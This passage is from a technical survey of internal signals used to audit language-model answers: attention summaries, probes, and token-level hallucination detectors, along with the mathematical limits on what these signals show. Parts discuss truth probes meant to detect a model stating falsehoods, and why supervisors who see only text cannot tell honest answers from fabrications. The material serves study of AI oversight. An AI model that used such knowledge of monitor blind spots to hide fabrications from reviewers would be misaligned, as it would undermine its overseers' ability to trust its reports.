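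An entry can list a fixed number of positions, which is easy to store but covers a different share of the attention for each token, or it can add positions until the list covers, say, 90%. With either method, recording the omitted share takes only two bytes and helps a reviewer see how widely the attention was spread. In the refund entry, the omitted share is 0.33 and the smallest listed weight is 0.05. No omitted position can have a larger weight than that, so the 0.33 must be spread over at least seven positions. The model may have drawn on much more of the conversation than the five listed tokens.

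### Scaling weights by the value vectors

A large weight on a short value vector can add less to the head's output than a small weight on a long one. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector after the output matrix is applied.

In a test on BERT, an older model that processes whole passages at once, the marker that separates two passages got large attention weights. The products of weight and value vector were still small, because the marker's value vectors tended to be short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and value-vector length was −0.69 for this marker, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

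In the four-head example, suppose the value vectors in every head have lengths of 0.1 for the first token, 1 for "not", 1 for "refund" and 0.5 for the comma. Multiplying the mean weights by these lengths gives 0.07, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.04, so "not" now ranks first. If the summary rescales these results to add up to 1, "not" has 0.62 and the first token has 0.18.

Length is still only part of a vector's effect, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add the direction:

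cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

Here ṽⱼ is the value vector after the output matrix, oᵢ is the output, and the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose two tokens add (0.6, 0) and (−0.2, 0.3) to the output, which is then (0.4, 0.3). By length alone, the second token accounts for more than a third of the total. By this formula it accounts for only 4%, because its vector is nearly perpendicular to the output. Unlike an attention weight, a contribution can also be negative.

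To compare the measures, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by each one, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw weights gave the least reliable ranking, scaling them by length improved it, and contribution weights gave the best. This is good evidence for scaling, but each token's score was an average over all later positions, so the list for a single generated token could be less reliable.

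### Following attention through the layers

Each of these rules describes where heads attended within a layer. Because later layers attend to vectors that already mix several tokens, attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it as follows. They average the heads in each layer into one matrix W and compute

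A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. Multiplying the matrices A of successive layers gives each original token's share.

For example, suppose a policy contains "30 days". In layer 1, "days" attends only to "30", while "30" and the later word "within" each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, "within" attends only to "days". A summary of layer 2 for "within" would list "days" with weight 1. Rollout assigns 0.25 to "30", 0.25 to "days" and 0.50 to "within" itself, so "30" appears even though "within" never attended to it directly.

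Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the model's prediction. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout weights. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the weights with a gradient-based measure of importance instead. Both correlations were close to 0.1, so the improvement may depend on the task.

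Both models could attend to earlier and later tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a model that attends only to earlier tokens, such as a text generator, rollout is biased towards the beginning of the text. The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If 0.66 of every other token's attention goes to the first token in each layer, rollout moves half that fraction, 0.33, of the share still on other tokens to the first token at each step. After ten layers, the first token holds 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%, of the total share.

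*AtMan* (2023) reported practical problems in adapting rollout to generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method of manipulating attention. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that rollout's "information flow" is a property of the calculation and does not describe exactly how the model's internal vectors change. Rollout ignores the MLP blocks and value vectors, and assumes that attention and the residual stream always contribute equally.

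### Why the first token gets so much attention

Attention sinks can distort measurements as well as summaries. Dangal and Shakya measured how a token's average attention weight falls with distance and found a jump at exactly 100 tokens, where the weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B was more than three times the weight at 5 tokens. Their sampling had sometimes placed the first token of the text at that distance, so they excluded that token from the analysis.

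The usual explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves a version of this idea for a simple task. The model must output the average of the vectors of all preceding tokens except the first when it reaches a trigger token, and zero at every other position.

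If a single-layer model put substantial attention on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, their value vectors would have to be close to zero for the model to output zero. It then couldn't recover the tokens' average at the trigger. The model avoids this by attending to the first token, which contains no information needed for the average. Ran-Milo proves that, as such a model's error approaches zero, the weight on the first token approaches 1 at every other non-trigger position, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at some such position.

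Attention that doesn't force the weights to add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink. Ran-Milo's experiments with small trained models agreed with both results. The task is artificial, but heads in real models behave similarly. One head in Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens when the input is computer code, but almost entirely to the first token when it is Wikipedia text.

The theorem explains why a sink is useful but not how a large model forms one. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply around layer 2, the same layer where the length of that token's vector jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the extremely large activations associated with sinks to a single layer. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the large vector triggers the sink.

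Sinks are worth keeping in the summary because they can do different things. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that attend to a sink in order to add nothing from heads that use one to send the same information to many positions. The attention weights look alike, but a sink that sends out information has a value vector of ordinary length, while a sink used to add nothing has a short one. If a sink gets 95% of the attention, no value vector is longer than 1 and the output is no longer than 0.05, the paper's formula limits the length of the sink's value vector to about 0.11.

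Fesser and colleagues found both kinds in large image models, so it is uncertain how common the second kind is in language models. Cunningham and Cirone found a third possibility in language models: the first token's value vector points against those of the other tokens, so attending to it partly cancels what they add. In all these cases, a large sink weight reflects what the head is doing more than the content of the first token.

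Simple rules for removing attention sinks can distort the other weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention weights in training, resets the first few tokens of a response to the average weight and rescales the rest. Applying this rule to the first token in the four-head example would set that token's weight to 0.25 and raise the weight of "not" from 0.22 to 0.49. A rule based on position can also miss sinks elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks at language tags and punctuation marks in the translation model NLLB-200. A safer option is to list the sink's weight separately and leave the other weights unchanged.

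### What a summary can mean in newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models in which every head can attend to every earlier token. Many recent open models don't work this way. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts the attention designs used in 138 open models, some of which combine several.

The most common change to attention, sharing keys and values among groups of heads, has little effect on a summary. It saves memory, and 96 of the models use it. Another 36 use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in a compressed form. In both designs each head still has its own query and weights, so the record only has to number the query heads. LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but 8 sets of keys and values.

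Sliding windows, used in 46 models, limit some layers to the most recent tokens. In the refund example, the policy's "30" is 193 positions before the token "within", so a layer with a 128-token window would give it zero weight whether or not it was relevant. Averaging over all layers also makes distant tokens look less important. In Meta's Muse Spark Open, 46 of the 62 layers have a window, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Even if every head in the other 16 layers attended only to one distant token, that token's mean weight would be just 0.26.

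Linear attention is a more serious obstacle because it has no softmax weights. A layer keeps a fixed-size state and updates it after each token, rather than comparing a query with every earlier key. According to SGLang, an open-source serving engine, Kimi K3 overwrites this state in place. The state mixes information from all earlier tokens and contains no list of attended positions. By Raschka's count, 23 models use this or a related design, and another 9 use other recurrent layers.

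Kimi K3.1 Pro uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, so an attention summary could cover only the other 24. In its predecessor, Kimi K3, these are every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus layer 93, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Kimi K3.1 Pro switches the same 24 layers to sparse attention. A separate component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens, and the heads attend only to those, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

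Sparse attention makes the full set of weights much smaller. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 96 heads and a context of 1,048,576 tokens, so the 24 layers with softmax attention would produce about 4.8 gigabytes of weights per token at full length. Selecting 2,048 tokens, with the same number of heads, would reduce this to about 9.4 megabytes. But a token can then have zero weight because the indexer left it out before any head could compare it with the query, so a complete record would also have to include the selected positions.

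At least 22 of the models in Raschka's count select positions in some way, including several of the leading open models of late 2026. The table shows what their attention summaries could contain.

| Model | Attention layers | What a summary can list |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear, 24 sparse | Up to 2,048 selected tokens per layer, in 24 layers |
| Tencent Hy4 | 78 sparse | Up to 2,048 selected tokens per layer |
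| Mistral Large 4 | 72 sparse | Up to 2,048 selected tokens, with some layers reusing a selection |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 sparse, of which 28 run twice | Selected tokens, with two sets of weights for the repeated layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 compressed, about half of them also sparse | Blocks of tokens, plus the last 128 tokens individually |
| Muse Spark Open | 46 sliding-window, 16 full | Individual tokens, with distant ones only in 16 layers |

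In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), an attended position may represent several tokens. Some layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, and others merge every 128. The smaller entries overlap, so each draws on 8 tokens. The policy's "30", at position 74, would be part of an entry that covers positions 68 to 75. A large weight on that entry wouldn't show whether the model used "30" or the words next to it. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, the first 128 tokens of the conversation would form a single entry. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the successor to DeepSeek-V4, uses compressed sparse attention in 38 of its 40 layers.

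DeepSeek-V4 also gives each head a learned constant that takes the place of a sink. The model adds the constant's exponential to the softmax denominator, so the token weights can add up to less than 1. With token scores of 2 and 0 and a constant of 3, the two tokens get about 0.26 and 0.04, and the remaining 0.7 goes to no token. A reviewer who subtracted the listed weights from 1 would wrongly conclude that the summary had left out most of the attended text.

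Other models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Muse Spark Open, use gates, which scale a head's output after it has computed the attention weights. If a gate is nearly closed, even a position with a weight of 0.80 adds almost nothing to the output, so value scaling has to include the gate. Ran-Milo notes that sinks do not appear in models with gated attention. But in image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the sinks that add nothing and increased the number of sinks that send out shared information.

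### What a summary must state

A reviewer can interpret an attention summary only if it includes at least the layers, the heads, the reduction rule and the share of attention omitted. The refund entry lists a weight of 0.11 for the "30" in the policy, but not the layers or heads it came from. A usable version might add "mean of raw weights, all 32 heads, layers 16 to 24, 0.33 omitted".

The summary has to state the full reduction rule, including any scaling or removal of sinks. In the four-head example, "not" has a weight of 0.22, 0.49, 0.62 or 0.80 depending on the rule, and ranks first or second. For models with sparse or compressed attention, the summary also has to state which positions were available and how many tokens each entry covers. If a model runs some layers twice, as GLM-5.4 does, a layer number is ambiguous unless the summary gives the pass.

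## What mathematics shows about the limits of both signals

A reviewer could draw false conclusions from the refund entry even if every number in it were exact. Some of the reasons follow from algebra alone, so they apply to any model.

### A perfect probe for a concept with no effect

Suppose a layer produces activations with only two numbers, h = (c, u). The first is 1 if the assistant's statement contradicts its instructions and 0 if it doesn't. The second is something else, such as how formal the reply should be. The next layer computes

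y = 0 · c + 3 · u

A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 detects every contradiction and never raises a false alarm. But changing c from 0 to 1 leaves y the same. If nothing else in the model depends on c, the concept is perfectly decodable and has no effect on the text.

Inside each MLP block of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, a token's vector expands to 3,072 numbers before a matrix compresses it to 768. The matrix can pass on at most 768 independent directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the remaining directions, at least 2,304 or three-quarters of the total, have no effect on anything later. A probe fitted to the 3,072 numbers could depend entirely on these discarded directions. This count doesn't apply to the residual stream, which many later components use, but a concept there can still have a negligible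 effect.

A model can also use a concept that a linear probe can't detect. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the concept be present when a = b. No linear probe classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly, but an MLP block can compute the product a · b and use it. Low probe accuracy can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

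Interventions can distinguish concepts a model uses from those it doesn't, but they can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and then computes 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃, which equals x. The first number in h matches the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. If the input is 1 and we replace its activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the component from the input 3, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 3. The output changed only because the intervention made the second number nonzero, which never happens in a normal run, so the result wrongly suggests that the network uses this direction to carry the input.

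Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP block of GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. Replacing the component along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average. When they left out the part of the direction that the next matrix discards, the reduction was only 14%, although the discarded part had no effect by itself.

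Similar algebra applies to steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect of a small change as linear. Under that approximation, if a direction doesn't affect the output, adding it to a steering vector gives another vector that works equally well. So the fact that a vector changes the output as intended doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of a concept.

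### What information the activations can hold

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and activations R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Processing data can't add information about T. Since a model computes its activations from the text, they can't hold more information about a property of the text than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove that the two amounts are equal if different sentences always produce different activations.

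They assumed this condition, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of it for text generators in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If a model starts from random weights and goes through standard training, any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last token, with probability 1. The proof requires smooth components, and storing numbers at reduced precision can break it. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also reconstructed exact prompts from the activations at every position of one layer, so an operator who deleted the prompts but kept those activations could still recover the prompts.

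The final vector at "within" in the refund answer should therefore identify the whole conversation up to that point, including the policy's "30". Whether the information was present is then a trivial question, and a successful probe shows only that a simple classifier can extract the concept. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and leave its exact definition to future work. The number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure of it, because a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if that layer is large enough.

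Ease of extraction still matters because later layers also have to extract what they use, and an attention head or an MLP block can easily recover a concept that one weighted sum can recover. Human reviewers have limits too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor with limited resources who sees only text can't always tell honest answers from plausible inventions. But a concept may be easy to extract partly because of the words themselves. When Pimentel and colleagues used probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, the activations of a multilingual BERT model gave more information than context-free word vectors in only five of them.

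Some facts are in neither the text nor the activations. If the shop extended its return period to 60 days without updating the assistant's instructions, the same answer would become true. The model would compute the same activations, so the factuality probe's score would still be 0.81. Karpowicz (2025) makes the general point in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* that, in the worst case, no internal signal can certify factual truth. Checking whether an answer stays within the supplied evidence is more feasible, because it requires only the answer and the evidence.

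### How a correlated feature can stand in for the concept

A probe can be accurate because it detects something that merely accompanies the concept. If 90% of the false statements in a dataset contain a number and 90% of the true ones don't, a probe that detects numbers is right 90% of the time without detecting falsehood.

Better features don't necessarily solve this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how strongly a statement contradicts the instructions, and the second measures how many figures it contains compared with the average. The training data has four examples:

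| Example | Contradiction | Figures | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, positive | 1 | 0.5 | present |
| Hard, negative | −1 | −0.5 | absent |
| Easy, positive | 3 | −1 | present |
| Easy, negative | −3 | 1 | absent |

A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0 classifies all four examples correctly, and the nearest ones are 1 away from its dividing line. Weights of (2, 1) also classify all four correctly, with the nearest examples 1.12 away. A training method that maximises this distance, called the margin, will produce (2, 1). Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution if training continues long enough. The probe then flags a new statement that is full of figures but doesn't contradict the instructions, such as (−1, 3), because its score of −2 + 3 = 1 is above the threshold.

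The correlation has to hold only for the hardest examples, and in the easy ones here it is reversed. A developer who checked it across the whole dataset could therefore miss the problem. In the refund entry, the flagged token is itself a number.

This also undermines a common test of whether a model uses a concept, in which researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether performance drops. Removing the direction (2, 1) changes the second number as well as the first, so a model that depended only on figures would perform worse, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been using the contradiction.

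### Different attention weights, same output

Suppose an attention head attends to three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.0. An attention summary would rank the second token first in one case and last in the other, but everything the model computes from the output would be the same. Any weights of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 0.5, give 2.0.

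Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove the general result in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. With n tokens, there are n unknown attention weights. The output gives d equations, one for each number in a value vector, and the rule that the weights add up to 1 gives one more. If n is greater than d + 1, the weights can vary in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are always above 0, so they stay positive after a small enough change in any of these directions.

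In the refund example, each head that can attend to the whole text at "within" has weights for 268 positions. If its value vectors have 128 numbers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, those weights can vary in at least 139 directions without changing the head's output. The number of such directions grows with the length of the text. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that vectors would need about a million numbers to preserve every difference between attention patterns over a million tokens.

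Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object, in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, that this count includes weights no head could produce. A head calculates its scores from queries and keys, so the number of independent rows in a text's score table can't exceed the length of a key. For a head with keys of length 64, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a group of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and every set would have required longer keys. But they tested only random alternatives, and they accept that the weights are still not unique in general.

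Another response is to remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder effective attention. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024), Naim and Asher propose a variant called efficient attention, whose weights still sum to 1. The table shows both for the three-token example.

| Version | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
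| Original weights | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Alternative weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Effective attention | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 2.0 |
| Efficient attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

Each method gives the same result for both sets of weights, which removes the ambiguity. But the first ranks token 3 highest only because it has the largest value, and the second ranks no token above the others. Either method can also produce negative weights. With original weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), efficient attention gives token 3 a weight of about −0.15, although Naim and Asher present the result as a probability distribution. A reviewer would get a unique list of weights, but it would be harder to interpret as a record of where the head attended.

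### Why attending to position 7 is not attending to word 7

Each position in an attention summary refers to a vector. After the first layer, the vector at position 7, for example, contains information from earlier tokens as well as from the token at that position. A head in any later layer that attends to position 7 therefore attends to this mixture, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*.

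The number of possible routes grows quickly with depth. At each layer, information can stay at its current position or move to a later one, so in a four-layer model it can get from the token at position 3 to position 7 by 35 routes, even with one head per layer. A summary of the last layer's attention covers only the final step of each route.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the vectors in BERT. The median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. That token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers, and a linear map could identify it from the final vector 93% of the time. A position label is therefore a fairly good guide to a vector's original token but a poor guide to what else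 the vector contains. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that deep vectors may all carry similar information, which would explain why raw attention was almost uniform in the upper layers of their six-layer model.

A token can also influence another indirectly, even when the attention weight between them is zero. A layer with a 128-token window can't attend from "within" to the policy's "30", which is 193 positions back, but two such layers can move information up to 254 positions by passing it through a token in between.

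Wu and colleagues prove that these routes give more influence to the beginning of the text. In a simplified network with one attention head per layer and no residual stream or MLP blocks, the first token's share of the total influence approaches 100% as the number of layers increases. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) add the residual stream and find that influence no longer has to concentrate on the first token. With a finite number of layers, influence is often highest at the beginning and end of the text.

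### How much the proofs leave open

These results show that an inference from a signal to a cause can fail, but not how often it fails in trained models. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model uses easily decodable concepts, though one might expect it to use many of them, because training changes its weights to improve its predictions.

Experiments have found both kinds of mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, the object vectors influenced the model's answer, even though probes could barely extract the count from them. In the final layers, probes extracted the count accurately, but changing the vectors had little effect on the answer.

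The mismatch can also be partial, with a probe picking up some of what the model uses along with much that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features and compared those most aligned with a true/false probe with those that most affected the model's answer. The two groups overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random ones.

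Some evidence suggests that short lists of attended tokens can capture most of what matters in attention. Joshi and colleagues restricted each head in Qwen3.5-27B to a few of its most attended tokens, plus 64 attention-sink tokens that were always available. On difficult retrieval tasks, the model did nearly as well with four selected tokens per head as with full attention. But each head chose its own tokens at each step, so the result doesn't show that a single list averaged over many heads would capture as much.

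The non-uniqueness argument is part of a long dispute over whether attention is explanation. One reply is that the weights a head used took part in the computation, even if other weights would have produced the same output. In the three-token example, the second token supplied 1.2 of the output of 2.0. Naim and Asher argue for a stricter standard, that weights can faithfully explain an output only if different weights would have changed it.

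How much the output depended on the second token varies with the comparison. Setting the token's value to zero lowers the output to 0.8. Removing the token makes softmax give the other two a weight of 0.5 each, and the output stays at 2.0. Removing the first token instead, which had a weight of only 0.2, changes the output to 2.25.

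## Accuracy tests of probes for factual error

Researchers measure how often a factuality flag is right by running the detector on answers outside its training data and comparing its scores with labels from people, fact-checkers or other models. The best token-level probes reach an AUC of about 0.9 on invented names and dates. Similar probes can score close to 0.5 on other kinds of error or on a new dataset, so much of the research is about what the detectors have learned to detect.

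### The first truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a difference-of-means probe for the same purpose in *The Geometry of Truth*. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) report that Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe fell to chance on negated sentences.

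A probe finding the right answer when the model gives a wrong one is not enough to show that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, the probe was right on 62.5% of yes/no questions, compared with 61.8% for the model's own answers. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on factual claims. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Disagreements in which both were confident were frequent only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many mistakes.

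The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets.

### Finding invented details token by token

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, gives the most detailed token-level results. The team asked five open models for long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not. The team trained linear probes on these labels at a layer 95% of the way through each model, and gave each detail the score of its highest-scoring token.

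If an audit record already stores token probabilities, a probe is useful only if it adds information that they don't provide. The table compares the AUC of the linear probe with that of the entropy of the model's token probabilities on two Llama models. The probe's training data did not include the medical and mathematical questions.

| Test set | Entropy, 8B model | Probe, 8B model | Entropy, 70B model | Probe, 70B model |
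|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The probe had a large advantage on long answers, but plain entropy did slightly better on short trivia answers from the smaller model. Semantic entropy, measured directly from several sampled answers, reached only 0.71 on the 70B model's long factual answers.

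Obeso and colleagues got better results by adding low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. With adapters, the AUC on the 70B model's long factual answers rose to 0.90, and the hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 65% to 72%. But adapters can change what the model writes, so an operator who added them to improve the audit record would also alter the system being audited. On the 8B model, a training penalty on such changes nearly removed this effect and kept the AUC at 0.89.

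At that setting, even the better detector would wrongly flag about one in ten correct details. The team also tried having the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, and the team concluded that the method isn't reliable enough for production use.

The labels are imperfect as well. In a check of 50 details, a human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels. When the team planted known errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. Some apparent mistakes by the probe may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

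These probes were trained on facts about the world, whereas the "60" in the refund answer contradicts the shop's instructions. For such errors, comparing the answer with the instructions may work as well as looking inside the model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several types of detector on Llama-3.1-8B and found that checking an answer against evidence became highly competitive when reference information was available.

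### Why token probability often misses errors

A token can have low probability because the model gives weight to several different answers, or because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a total probability of about 0.50 to tokens that could begin one of the cathedral's names, including "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). But the most probable token was "Mos" (0.31), so the model began a wrong answer.

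In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the generated token separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, even at the token where the answer began. Nine instruction-tuned models assigned a combined probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens of the correct answer in 16% to 47% of their wrong short answers. The share was highest in the largest models.

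That range probably overstates how often the model was close to being right. In about 80% of these cases, the model generated a correct first token but a wrong continuation, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Some of the probability on "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine" from the start. The clearer cases, in which the model generated a wrong first token, made up 3% to 10% of all errors. The near-tie between "60" and "30" in the refund answer resembles these clearer cases.

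Probability also tends to show where an error begins but not how far it extends. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, cites Snel and Oh's finding that entropy detects the first token of an unsupported passage with an AUC near 0.8 but does little better than chance on the tokens after it. Once the model has written an invented first name, a matching surname may be easy to predict.

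### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, by Mason and Anand, gives a theoretical argument for recording internal signals. They call a model honest if it answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has a correct answer, and declines to answer with probability at least 1 − ε when it doesn't, where ε is less than 0.5.

Their first theorem concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question. One example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?", where the study exists in one possible world but not in another. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model gives each possible response with the same probability in both. If ε is 0.1, honesty requires a probability of at least 0.9 for the correct answer in the first world and at least 0.9 for declining in the second.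 The model can't meet both requirements, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 1.8.

In the second theorem, the model can consult documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. But it must learn to do so from a supervisor who sees only text and can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking a plausible fabrication would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same question and answer in each and gives the same reward. The training update is then the same too, so the model gets no signal to answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more judges doesn't help if each sees only what the previous judge passes on. The proof assistant Lean has verified that the updates are identical, but the conclusion that training therefore can't produce honest behaviour rests on an informal argument.

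The second theorem does not apply to a supervisor who can easily look up Dr. Yamamoto. The first theorem also limits internal signals, because they too would be identical in both worlds. Recording more than the text helps only if the model computes grounded answers differently from invented ones, which only an experiment can establish.

Mason and Anand tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 200 questions, half of them answerable and half about things like invented people, future events and non-existent papers. The models' self-reported confidence had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, so it tended to be higher when they were wrong. Answer length had an AUC of 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Per-token entropy had an average AUC of 0.757, pooled over the models. On five other models, including DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, entropy estimated from the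 five most probable tokens had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.88.

Entropy's lead over text is smaller than it appears from these figures. Reversing the ranking turns an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72, so a supervisor who knew that confidence was inverted could use it almost as well as entropy. Entropy's score of 0.757 also comes from separating answerable from unanswerable questions, which doesn't directly test whether an answer is false.

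In a second experiment, closer to what a reviewer would do, Mason and Anand used different signals to choose which answers to verify, and replaced the fabrications they found with an admission that the system couldn't answer. Without checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. The table shows the percentage after checking, with the results expected from random and perfect selection added for comparison.

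| How answers are selected | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Answer length | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Perfect selection (calculated) | 85.8 | 95.8 | 100 |

With 10% of the answers checked, about 59% of those selected by entropy were wrong, compared with 34% of those selected by length and 24% of those selected at random. Selecting by entropy saves a reviewer work, but it still missed many of the errors.

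On citations, the entropy signal reversed. Invented references followed a familiar format, such as "Smith et al., 2024", and had low entropy, while real references required specific details and had higher entropy. A reviewer who treated high entropy as a warning would have checked the real citations first. The lookup in the table handles this case by searching for the cited source. A practised refusal such as "I don't know" also has low entropy, so as models get better at declining, entropy becomes less useful for telling honest responses from confident errors.

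The paper is unclear about whether fabricated responses normally have higher or lower entropy than grounded ones. One figure caption describes plausible fabrications as having high entropy, and another describes fabricated responses as having the lower entropy. An operator would have to check which is true for their own questions before setting a threshold.

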